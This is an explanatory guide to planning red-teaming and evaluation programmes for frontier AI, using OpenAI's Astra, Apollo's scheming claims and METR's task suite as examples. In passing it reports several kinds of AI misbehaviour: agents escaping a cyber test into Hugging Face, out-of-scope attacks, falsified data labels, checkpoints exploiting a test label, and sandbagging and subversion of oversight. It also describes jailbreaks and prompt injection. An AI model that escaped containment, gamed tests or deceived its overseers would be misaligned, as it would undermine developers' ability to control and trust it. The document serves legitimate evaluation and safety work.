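# Organising and planning red-teaming and evaluation programmes for frontier AI systems

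## What evaluation and red-teaming programmes do

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems. They test these systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice grow a pathogen; for unwanted behaviour, such as lying about finished work; and for weaknesses in the protections meant to prevent harm. An evaluation and red-teaming programme is the standing organisation that runs these tests, made up of people, computers, schedules and rules about who sees which result. Depending on the results, a developer may change the training, restrict which of its own staff can use a model, add protections, delay a release or limit it to vetted customers.

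Developers do much of this work themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Non-profit groups, security firms and government institutes also take part, largely on terms that the developer agrees to, because no law required companies to use outside evaluators when NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported on the field.

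### The basic terms

An **evaluation** is a planned test that measures what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its protections stop it from doing. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's flagship model in September, describes a test of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. The model received credit for a question only when it picked every true statement and no false one. Astra scored 55.78%. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the questions, had found that 36 virologists averaged 22.1%.

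**Red teaming** is a structured search for failures by people or programs acting as an adversary would. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that red teamers got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, by describing harmless things that look similar. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. A **campaign** is one red-teaming effort with a set scope, team, system and end date. In a 2023 campaign on biological misuse, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts who probed its model. This case appears in the *Issue Brief* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which collects exercises by the forum's members.

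An evaluation usually produces a figure that a team can compare across models, while a red team produces examples of failure. After a workshop in December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that there are none.

An **assessment** is a judgement on whether a claim about a system holds, based on evaluations, documents and interviews. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from very low to low. It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, which is evidence that a question set would not supply.

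Other terms specify what a team has tested. A **checkpoint** is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that it checked for deliberate underperformance by sampling 1,000 transcripts, the full records of test runs, from a mixture of checkpoints that included two partly trained ones. A **harness** consists of the tools, prompts, memory and control program through which a model carries out a task. One of the Astra tests used Codex, OpenAI's coding product, as the harness, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents.

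**Elicitation** means drawing out the strongest performance a system can give. Evaluators need it because a model that refuses a question looks weaker than it is. OpenAI recorded a score of 63.33% for Astra on 60 questions about hands-on biological knowledge, but many of the lost marks were refusals. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper bound of 90.00%, which is above the 80% mark that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. For its most sensitive biology tests, the company also ran a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual trained refusals. CSET found that people often use "red teaming" and "elicitation" interchangeably, even though red teaming is meant to find how a system fails and elicitation to measure how strong it is.

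A **safeguard** is a filter, monitor, refusal or access limit meant to prevent harm. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than its predecessor on cybersecurity tasks when tested without safeguards, but about equal when tested with them. Readers therefore need to know whether safeguards were on to interpret such a result.

A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections or stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish when given only a broad goal. What counts as "many" or "well-defended" is partly a matter of judgement that no single score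 can settle.

### A short history

The term "red-teaming" comes from American military exercises that set "blue teams" against "red teams" playing the enemy. Computer-security specialists adopted it for staged break-ins, and CSET traces its use in AI to them. The term fits AI less well because testers still disagree about what it means to "break" a model, whereas in a network break-in the target and the meaning of success are fairly clear.

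OpenAI made preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex, but its external red teaming of frontier models began with DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to Ahmad and colleagues. That August, the company started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, eventually enlisting 41 in fields from chemistry to law. The Frontier Model Forum describes two later rounds by Microsoft. In the first, more than 20 specialists explored the raw GPT-4 model with open instructions. In the second, a group of more than 50 tested Bing Chat, the product built on GPT-4, in weekly sprints. They worked from a list of known risks and still found new ones. Google DeepMind had one language model write questions to elicit offensive replies from another, and about 500,000 of them did.

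Those early tests were mostly conversations or requests for images. Models now use tools, write and run code, and carry out multi-step tasks, so testers have to judge actions as well as answers. A single run can last a day or more. Poor containment can cause real damage, as it did in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

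### Who does the work

A developer's own teams cover the whole range of risks and have the most access. For example, OpenAI's red teamers could read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and the company's internal safeguard policies, and they used both to refine their attacks. Internal teams are expected to give their employer evidence for its decisions and, often, fixes for the problems they find. Outsiders bring specialist knowledge and some independence. The table lists the main outside work that OpenAI reported for Astra and compares it with the work reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

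| Tester | Task | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio (non-profit) | Biological ability, with and without refusals; biological safeguards | Scores and expert review; with safeguards on, 82.9% of designated harmful requests refused and 95.3% of harmless ones allowed |
| Irregular (security firm) | Hacking, in sealed environments | 86 of 226 challenges solved in one suite, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol; newly found flaws for disclosure to software makers |
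| Gray Swan (security firm) | Prompt injection: hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads | Estimated attack success within 15 attempts of 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | Jailbreaks: prompts that get round a model's refusals | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |
| Apollo Research (evaluator of deceptive behaviour) | Deception and sabotage, in six staged environments | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
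| UK AI Security Institute (government) | Attacks on out-of-scope targets in simulated hacking tests; traits that could help a model evade monitoring | Out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out |

OpenAI gives the private red-teaming organisations the narrow task of supplying full records of their attacks, so that its staff can reproduce each one and fix the weakness. Apollo and the UK institute report on the model's behaviour, and both heavily qualified their findings. Apollo had three days for its work. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. The UK institute made no claim about whether monitoring of Astra works overall. Being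 named in a system card therefore does not mean that an outside tester endorses the model.

Some evaluators now carry out whole assessments inside the developer, with access to internal material. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo are to spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports under a November 2026 agreement. They are to judge four claims, including that training did not reward the model for subverting its safeguards. Tests on the finished model could not settle that claim, so the agreement also covers training data, earlier checkpoints and conversations with researchers.

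### One model from training to release

An evaluation specialist told NPR that testing before a release is usually a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests. The Astra case shows when in the process the tests take place, though the account is the developer's own.

During training, the researchers who train the model are the first to use the results. OpenAI ran evaluations on interim checkpoints and monitored training runs for signs of misbehaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, it also paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger runs for future versions until 28 August. By then, an assessment had already concluded that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI tightened security in response to that provisional finding, for example by encrypting checkpoints, well before anyone had established whether Astra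 would reach the threshold.

Astra then had to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it stays within its instructions and permissions) before staff could use it as a coding agent, and a period of restricted use followed. To forecast how the model would behave in that role, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees and had Astra produce the next turn in each. An automated monitor flagged 34 of these turns as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results inform decisions about internal access. OpenAI cautions that they are less informative about customer use, because customers' tasks differ.

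Before release, testers had to determine whether Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 more recent ones. Its experts also watched the model attack a well-defended browser and operating system. The company based its Critical designation on all of this evidence. Jailbreak testing ran in parallel, and engineers added protections against the attacks that succeeded. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then received an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the decision.

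After Astra's release on 3 September, the work moved to live monitoring. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions while the model works for customers, and can pause a conversation. Other staff review accounts that show signs of misuse. On 22 September, OpenAI also corrected its published scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

Outside evaluators have mostly seen models only late in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that, until recently, they often received the final checkpoint shortly before public release, although some of the worst risks may arise long before then, when a company uses a model internally.

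### Three kinds of work

For someone who has to plan a programme, the subject of a test matters less than how much the team knows before it starts.

**Repeatable testing** follows known steps. OpenAI keeps a fixed set of hostile prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, runs each new model on it and counts the refusals. The planner knows the number of prompts, the computing they need and the scoring method, and can estimate from the last run how long the next will take. The results still need careful interpretation. OpenAI's attack programs wrote the prompts to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to look worse than Astra. The tests also need upkeep. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too close to perfect for the results to be useful in comparing them.

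**Development of new tests** takes an unknown amount of work, even when the aim is clear. OpenAI wanted to test whether a model could help an expert design a new biological threat, and it needed a harmless task as a proxy for that ability. One such task used SHP2, a well-studied human protein. A biotechnology company supplied unpublished laboratory measurements for 411 mutations, and the model had to predict about half of them from the rest. The team said it was difficult to decide what score should cause alarm. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, it provisionally chose 0.60, on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. Astra, the model tested, scored 0.40.

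A planner could have listed the first steps of that job (find data, write the task, consult experts) but could not have predicted the number of revisions. Some faults appear only when models take the test. In an older protein test, the designers did not tell the model how many of five candidates were correct. Some interim checkpoints inferred the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true", which was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

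In **open-ended search**, neither the findings nor the tasks are known at the start. In the browser attack, for example, the experts gave Astra a goal and some standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had the model adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Nobody could have planned this second job, because it arose from the result of the first. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has an even looser brief under its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI. It will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed, and can choose what to investigate and how, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). A manager can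 fix the people, access and budget for such work. The budget can be large, and one measured part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

Red-teaming findings can be turned into routine tests. Open-ended red teaming of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the red teamers' originals, then used an automated classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote each bad request. Staff could easily repeat this test on later versions. Such tests eventually stop being useful, and new ones have to be developed. OpenAI is already considering retiring two of the four biology tests it ran on Astra for its "High" threshold.

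## Breaking a risk into claims, tests and tasks

The worry that AI could help criminals attack companies is too broad to test because it doesn't specify which criminals, which companies or how much help. Evaluators narrow such a worry in stages until they have a claim that a test could support or refute, and only then divide up the work. For example, a developer might want to know whether its new model would make it easier to extort money from mid-sized companies.

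### From a harm to a test

The team first writes down the harm, in this case that criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment for the key. It then writes a threat model, which describes who or what could cause the harm, by which steps and with what resources. Here the actors are five people with ordinary computer skills and $50,000 to spend. They have to log in with an employee's password, move from that employee's computer to the main file server, take control of the server, copy the files out, and encrypt the originals.

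According to CSET, the threat model determines which tests are allowed and which responses count as harmful. In one of its examples, an office assistant can read and send email and has access to company data. Attackers hide instructions in a message, and the assistant fails if it follows them and sends out the data. In another, a general chatbot fails if it gives legal advice that users, who may have no legal training, might rely on in court. Nobody is attacking the chatbot, so hackers would be poorly suited to testing it. CSET compares this to a bank that gives its red team lockpicks if it fears burglars and personnel files if it fears a persuasive caller. Even if the vault withstands the lockpicks, the bank hasn't learned how its employees would respond to the caller.

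The team next looks for the step at which AI help would matter most. Suppose that, without AI, the group would get past the password step 80% of the time, because criminals sell stolen passwords, and past each of the last two steps 90% of the time. It would take control of the server only 5% of the time, because none of its members knows how to move through a network. Multiplying the four rates gives about 3% for the whole attack. A model that raised the success rate at the password step to 100% would increase this to 4%, while one that raised the rate at the server step to 80% would increase it to 52%, so the team tests the server step first. The estimates can be rough, because even quite large errors would not change the ranking, but they should come from people who know how such groups work.

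The claim then has to name the starting point, the resources and the outcome. The team might write: "Starting from an ordinary employee's account, with $2,000 of computing per attempt and no human help, the model can take control of the main file server in a company network of about 50 machines with ordinary defences." Because it allows no human help, this claim is stricter than the threat model, in which five people could step in whenever the model got stuck. To cover that case, the team would need another claim and a test of people working with the model.

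For the test, the team builds 12 simulated networks and gives the model ten attempts at each. The threat model helps to set these numbers. At $2,000 an attempt the group can afford 25 attempts, so a success rate of one in 25, or 4%, would bring it one success on average for its money. A model with that rate would fail ten attempts in a row about two times in three, so ten failures would reveal little. It would fail all 120 attempts less than 1% of the time, provided that the attempts were independent of each other. (Ten attempts at the same network are not fully independent, which is a reason to build more networks rather than repeat the same few.)

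Before the first run, the team also sets a rule for interpreting the results. It might treat the claim as supported if the model takes control of the server in at least three different networks and a reviewer confirms that each success was genuine. Requiring three networks prevents one badly built network from determining the result. The team might treat the claim as unsupported at this budget if no attempt succeeds and the model gets no further with $2,000 than with $1,000. Any other result would lead to another round with more computing. If the team chose the rule after seeing the scores, pressure to release the model could easily influence the choice.

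There may be no obvious place to set such a threshold, as OpenAI found when choosing an alarm level for its protein-design test. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, offers two ways round the problem. Evaluators can name failures that they will not accept whatever the overall score, and retest until the developer has fixed them. In other cases, they can compare the system with its earlier versions, with people doing the same work or with similar systems. The extortion test's threshold is instead based on what the attackers can afford, so the result is only as good as the estimate of their budget.

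### Three kinds of claim

The extortion claim is about what a model can do at its strongest. Other claims are about how well safeguards hold, or how one model compares with another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates these three kinds of claim because each needs a different set-up, and a good result in one set-up can be misleading evidence for another kind.

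To test a claim about capability, evaluators should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools, harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5, one of its earlier models, did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long run as the record grows. A tester who left compaction out would have measured a weaker system than an attacker could assemble. In a UK AI Security Institute evaluation that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. When performance is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the system can do, and OpenAI wants reports to make that clear.

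A claim about safeguards needs to be tested against the strongest credible attack by the adversary in the threat model. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. A test with simple one-off prompts could have supported only a claim about resistance to such prompts. OpenAI adds that a test with too large a budget can overstate the problem. This is true, but developers benefit from this argument, so the team should base the budget on a threat model it wrote before testing began.

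To compare models, evaluators hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and run every model through the same harness or small set of harnesses. METR does this when it estimates time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model can complete with a given reliability. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new testing software, it reran models so that the effects of these changes would not be mistaken for progress in the models. But a shared harness may suit one model better than another and understate what both could do.

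A developer that wanted all three answers about extortion would therefore have to plan three sets of runs. The first would test the model's strongest performance, with the usual refusals removed and a harness tuned for network attacks. The second would test the safeguards by switching them back on and having skilled attackers try to get past them. The third would run the new model and the previous one through the same unchanged harness to find out whether the new one is more dangerous. If the developer tried to save money by comparing the new model's score in the tuned harness with the old model's published score, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the harness.

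OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, because that is the interface its customers are likely to use. This argument is reasonable for misuse by ordinary customers but weaker for a well-funded attacker, who may build a better one.

### One question, four claims

The three kinds do not cover what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has not worked out how outsiders should evaluate such tendencies. Apollo Research has proposed a way to break down one of the hardest questions about them, whether a model could covertly work against its own developer.

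The proposal grew out of work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how a developer could build one for scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Because people use "scheming" for a range of behaviour, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the question. It asks whether models ever attempt to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. Apollo holds that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence in order to continue safely:

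1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Each claim needs different evidence. An assessor would check the first against training data, records of what the training rewarded, and saved checkpoints. The second needs experiments on the model, the third needs logs of the model's work inside the company, and the fourth needs tests of the monitoring, for example with planted cases of subversive reasoning.

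The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If subversive reasoning would go unnoticed, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence, because the record would look much the same whether or not the model had attempted anything. Evaluation results would also be weaker evidence, because testers often read a model's reasoning to learn whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test. If the fourth claim failed, an assessor who still counted the other three as upheld would therefore be far too optimistic.

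Small changes of wording also matter. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announces Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI, asks whether evaluations can elicit subversion and whether subversive reasoning would be detectable. Both questions are easier to answer favourably than the original claims are to establish. A model might show no subversion in tests because it recognises them, and a monitor that can detect subversive reasoning might not cover every place where staff use the model.

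Apollo is to assess the claims in two stages, according to the OpenAI announcement that thezvi quotes. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised access to material including checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. This stage probably ends with the claim about training, because Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. That order would make sense, because if assessors found that training had rewarded subversion, they would know what to look for in the later tests and logs.

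Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded assessments in general should aim to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. This has an advantage over a general review because a specific claim can turn out to be false. But the developer chooses the claims and may leave out the ones it could not defend.

### Dividing the work into packages

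Once a team has its claim and its reading rule, someone still has to build the networks, hire the testers and read the transcripts. The standard project-management tool for dividing up such work is the work breakdown structure, which the Project Management Institute's *Work Breakdown Structure* (2026) defines as a hierarchy that splits everything a project must deliver into smaller components. The smallest components are work packages, each with one party responsible for it. A companion document records what each package includes, who owns it, what it depends on and how to tell when it is finished, while dates go in a separate schedule.

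Two rules matter most. The structure has to contain all the work in scope and nothing else, which the institute calls the 100% rule. Teams also have to build it from deliverables rather than activities. For example, an entry should be "a reviewed set of 120 transcripts", which a team can check it has, rather than "hold weekly red-team meetings", which could continue indefinitely without producing any evidence.

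For the extortion test, the structure might have eight packages.

| Package | Owner | Inputs | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Cybercrime analyst | Incident reports; interviews with investigators | Two outside investigators accept the actors, steps and budget as realistic, and the programme head signs the claim and reading rule |
| Task set | Test designer | Threat model; records of real intrusions | Twelve network designs exist, each with a written solution and an automatic check for control of the server |
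| Human baselines | Baseline coordinator | Task set; working test environment; hired security testers | Three testers have attempted every network, and the coordinator has logged their times and results |
| Test environment | Infrastructure engineer | Network designs; isolation rules | A colleague completes all 12 written solutions in it, and a security team finds no way out to the internet |
| Elicitation | Research engineer | Model without its usual refusals; practice networks separate from the 12 | Three successive improvements to the harness bring no further gain, or the budget runs out and the engineer records that the result will be a lower bound |
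| Runs | Evaluation engineer | Chosen checkpoint; final harness; test environment | All 120 attempts have ended without technical faults, and their transcripts are in storage |
| Transcript review | Security analyst who did not build the tasks | Transcripts; automatic scores; reading rule | Two reviewers have read every apparent success and an agreed sample of failures, and have settled their disagreements |
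| Report | Assessment lead | Threat model; baselines; reviewed results | An outside reader can trace every figure to a transcript, and the conclusion follows the reading rule |

The rows are only roughly in the order of the work. The human testers cannot start until the environment exists, but if they show that a network has no workable solution, that network goes back to the test designer. The research engineer uses the practice networks to avoid tuning the harness to the 12 networks that count towards the result.

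The table does not yet meet the 100% rule. During the runs, the model may find a previously unknown flaw in commercial software, and no package includes telling the software's maker. The team can add this task to the transcript review or create a ninth package, but it should decide before the model finds such a flaw.

The institute warns that projects in which people and AI systems share the work often fail at poorly specified handoffs between packages, even when the structure includes every task. Suppose the security analyst discovers that the model reached the server only because a simulated firewall was off. The infrastructure engineer has to repair the network, the evaluation engineer has to repeat ten attempts, and someone has to find $20,000 for the computing. If the plan names the person who decides on repeats and sets money aside for them, the correction is routine. Without such a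 person, a team close to its deadline may quietly drop the network and report on only the other 11.

The institute advises splitting the work until one owner can estimate and track each package, and stopping before the detail takes more effort to manage than it is worth. The runs could easily be split into 12 batches, one for each network. Elicitation is hard to split in advance, because the research engineer decides what to try next after seeing what the last change did. The table therefore gives that package a budget and a stopping condition instead of a list of tasks. The institute's method allows this, because teams can define the upper levels first and fill in the lower ones as the work becomes clearer.

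### When the parts do not add up

Splitting a risk into steps makes it easier to test, but the team then has to work out what the separate results imply for the whole attack. Suppose the team tests all four steps of the extortion separately, and the model passes each in 80% of runs. If the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the odds at the next, the chance of completing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

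Independence is a strong assumption, and the four figures alone are compatible with any chance of completing the whole attack from 20% to 80%. Suppose the model fails each of the four steps in two out of ten networks. If one security product causes all the failures, they occur in the same two networks, and the model completes the attack in the other eight. If each step fails in a different pair of networks, the model completes the attack in only two. A team that has tested the steps separately cannot tell these situations apart unless it records which networks each step failed in.

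With a second independent try at each step, the model passes each one 96% of the time and the whole chain 85% of the time. In a real network, though, a failed try may set off an alarm. If half of all failures end the attack, allowing one retry per step raises the success rate to 88% for each step and 60% for the chain. The attackers can also move on to another company, and with a 41% chance at each, targeting three companies would give them a 79% chance of at least one success.

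For this reason OpenAI suggests that reports cover the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. In the extortion case, if a model succeeded in only 5% of attempts and each attempt cost $2,000, a success would cost $40,000 on average. That is within the group's $50,000 budget, even though a 5% success rate might look harmless.

Testing each step separately can also misjudge a model's ability in ways that no calculation on the step results can correct. To test the copying step alone, the tester has to give the model control of the server. In a real attack, the model would get there after hours of work, perhaps with half its notes wrong and an administrator already suspicious, so separate tests can overstate its ability. They can also understate it, because a model that finds an administrator's password in a shared folder may skip most of the expected steps. Singapore AISI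 recommends scoring agents on partial progress, but warns that checking for an exact sequence of actions can mislead when an agent can reach the goal another way.

The remedy is to test the whole chain as well as its parts. The UK AI Security Institute has done this with a simulated 32-step network attack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint of that model did so in 6 of 10.

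An average of 16 steps is hard to interpret by itself. If all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, a model with that average would finish about one run in five. If every run stopped at the same obstacle after step 16, the model would never finish. The consequences for a company under attack would be very different, so a report should give the furthest step reached in each run.

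The completion rates show how much small improvements at each step affect a long chain. If the steps are independent and equally hard, finishing 30% of the time requires a 96.3% success rate at each step, and finishing 60% of the time requires 98.4%. A team that tested the steps separately would need hundreds of runs of each to notice this difference of about two percentage points, even though it doubles the rate of completed attacks. The comparison between the two checkpoints is suggestive at best, because ten attempts are very few. Two models with the same true completion rate of 45% would show a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 about a quarter of the time. The evidence that Mythos Preview can complete the simulated attack is much firmer, because a single genuine success is enough to establish it.

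Even a test of the full chain takes place in a setting that the testers built. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond that setting. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, note that results at one level may not carry over to another. They cite a randomised trial by METR in which software tasks took longer with agent tools, contrary to expectations. Claims about what people can do with a model's help therefore need tests with people.

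Widening the test has its own drawbacks. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each move from a model to a full system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. Wider tests also cost more. Chen and colleagues report that evaluating several of the agents on ExploitBench cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. A sensible programme would run cheap tests of single steps often, to see where a model is improving, and save the full chain for decisions that depend on whether the whole attack works.

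### Threats that nobody listed

Breaking down a risk this way starts from a threat that someone has already thought of, so it can miss others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, the actor was the model under test rather than an outside criminal, and the weak point was the containment around it. A team could have run the extortion test perfectly and learned nothing about that danger. Apollo Research points out that tests on a final checkpoint would have come too late to catch it. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

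Ready-made tools can narrow the list further without anyone noticing. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and related tools and found that threat models are built into their designs. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, centres on prompt injection. A tool that tries to trick an office assistant into emailing out secrets does not fully represent the risk that the assistant will destroy computer systems on its own while working for a user who means no harm. A team that chooses its tools before defining its threat model may end up testing mostly for the threats those tools were designed around.

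Singapore AISI recommends listing all the categories and variations of a risk in advance and drawing test cases from each. This helps testers avoid neglecting part of a known risk, for example by testing a chatbot only in English, but it cannot cover categories that nobody has thought of.

Open-ended search covers some of what remains, because the testers can change direction after each finding, as METR may do at OpenAI. But according to the announcement that thezvi quotes, the first phase of METR's search covers misaligned behaviour in only one training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage in which a model learns by trial and reward). That phase would not cover a danger that arose in a different run or from the way staff used a finished model.

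Outsiders can also examine the list itself. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. The aim is to find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Such a review can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing, or that a known kind of misbehaviour has no test.

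Two teams that search for failures separately can use the overlap in their findings to make a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed. If one team finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 are common to both, the second team has found half of the first team's failures. If it also found about half of all the failures, the total would be around 30, of which the teams together have found 25. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy failures and miss the obscure ones.

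A failure that is not on the list has to be added to the plan before anyone can test for it routinely. Someone writes a threat model for it, identifies the step that matters most and drafts a claim. Under the Project Management Institute's rules, work outside the work breakdown structure needs authorisation, so a programme that pays for open-ended search should also set aside people and money to follow up the findings.

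## Building tests and checking their results

Once a team has chosen a claim to test, it has to build relevant tasks and then check that each score has the cause it appears to have. Both jobs usually take longer than running the tests. METR's suite of software tasks is a useful example because METR has published how much human time the tasks took, how many it had to repair, and how the results became harder to interpret as models improved.

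### How METR's suite works

METR uses the suite to estimate time horizons. Most of the tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection that METR described in a 2025 paper. In full, HCAST has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a study that reuses some of them. The HCAST tasks cover machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. The model typically has to explore a computer environment, write and run code, fix its mistakes and produce a file or value that a program checks.

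*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) combined 97 HCAST tasks with seven eight-hour research tasks and 66 tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less. One HCAST task, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to convert data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. METR measured such times by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. On the HCAST and eight-hour research tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks that had no human baseline.

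METR then runs a model on every task and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. A model therefore has a 50% chance on tasks exactly as long as its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizon. If the factor is five, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, about 64% of one-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

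The curve assumes that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. A team that builds a similar suite should plot success against human time early on. If longer tasks in some range are no harder for models, paying for more tasks in that range will do little to separate a strong model from a weak one.

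METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of these 31 tasks, and the other 26 times are estimates. It had measured six of the original 14. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

### From a draft to a working task

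Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can complete long software projects without help. One test task is to repair a payment system that loses records under heavy load. The designer writes the instructions, prepares the faulty system, limits time and computing power, and lists anything the model may not do, such as switching off the logging. The list matters because METR believes the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

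A colleague who has not seen the solution then attempts the task with the same instructions and tools as the model. This often exposes a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. It also gives a rough estimate of how long the task takes a person. METR uses times from such quality checks for some tasks that lack a reliable baseline.

The designer next tests the scoring program. It should accept the colleague's repair and a correct repair that uses a different method. It should reject an untouched system and one that appears to work because it deletes every record it fails to save. If the program gives a score on a scale, the team must also decide which score counts as success. Kwa and colleagues used the target the human testers were asked to reach, and for the eight-hour research tasks they used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

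A task can pass all these checks and still reward work that nobody would accept. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The repaired payment system might pass every automatic test but be impossible to maintain. If the claim is about useful work, an engineer should review a sample of the solutions that passed.

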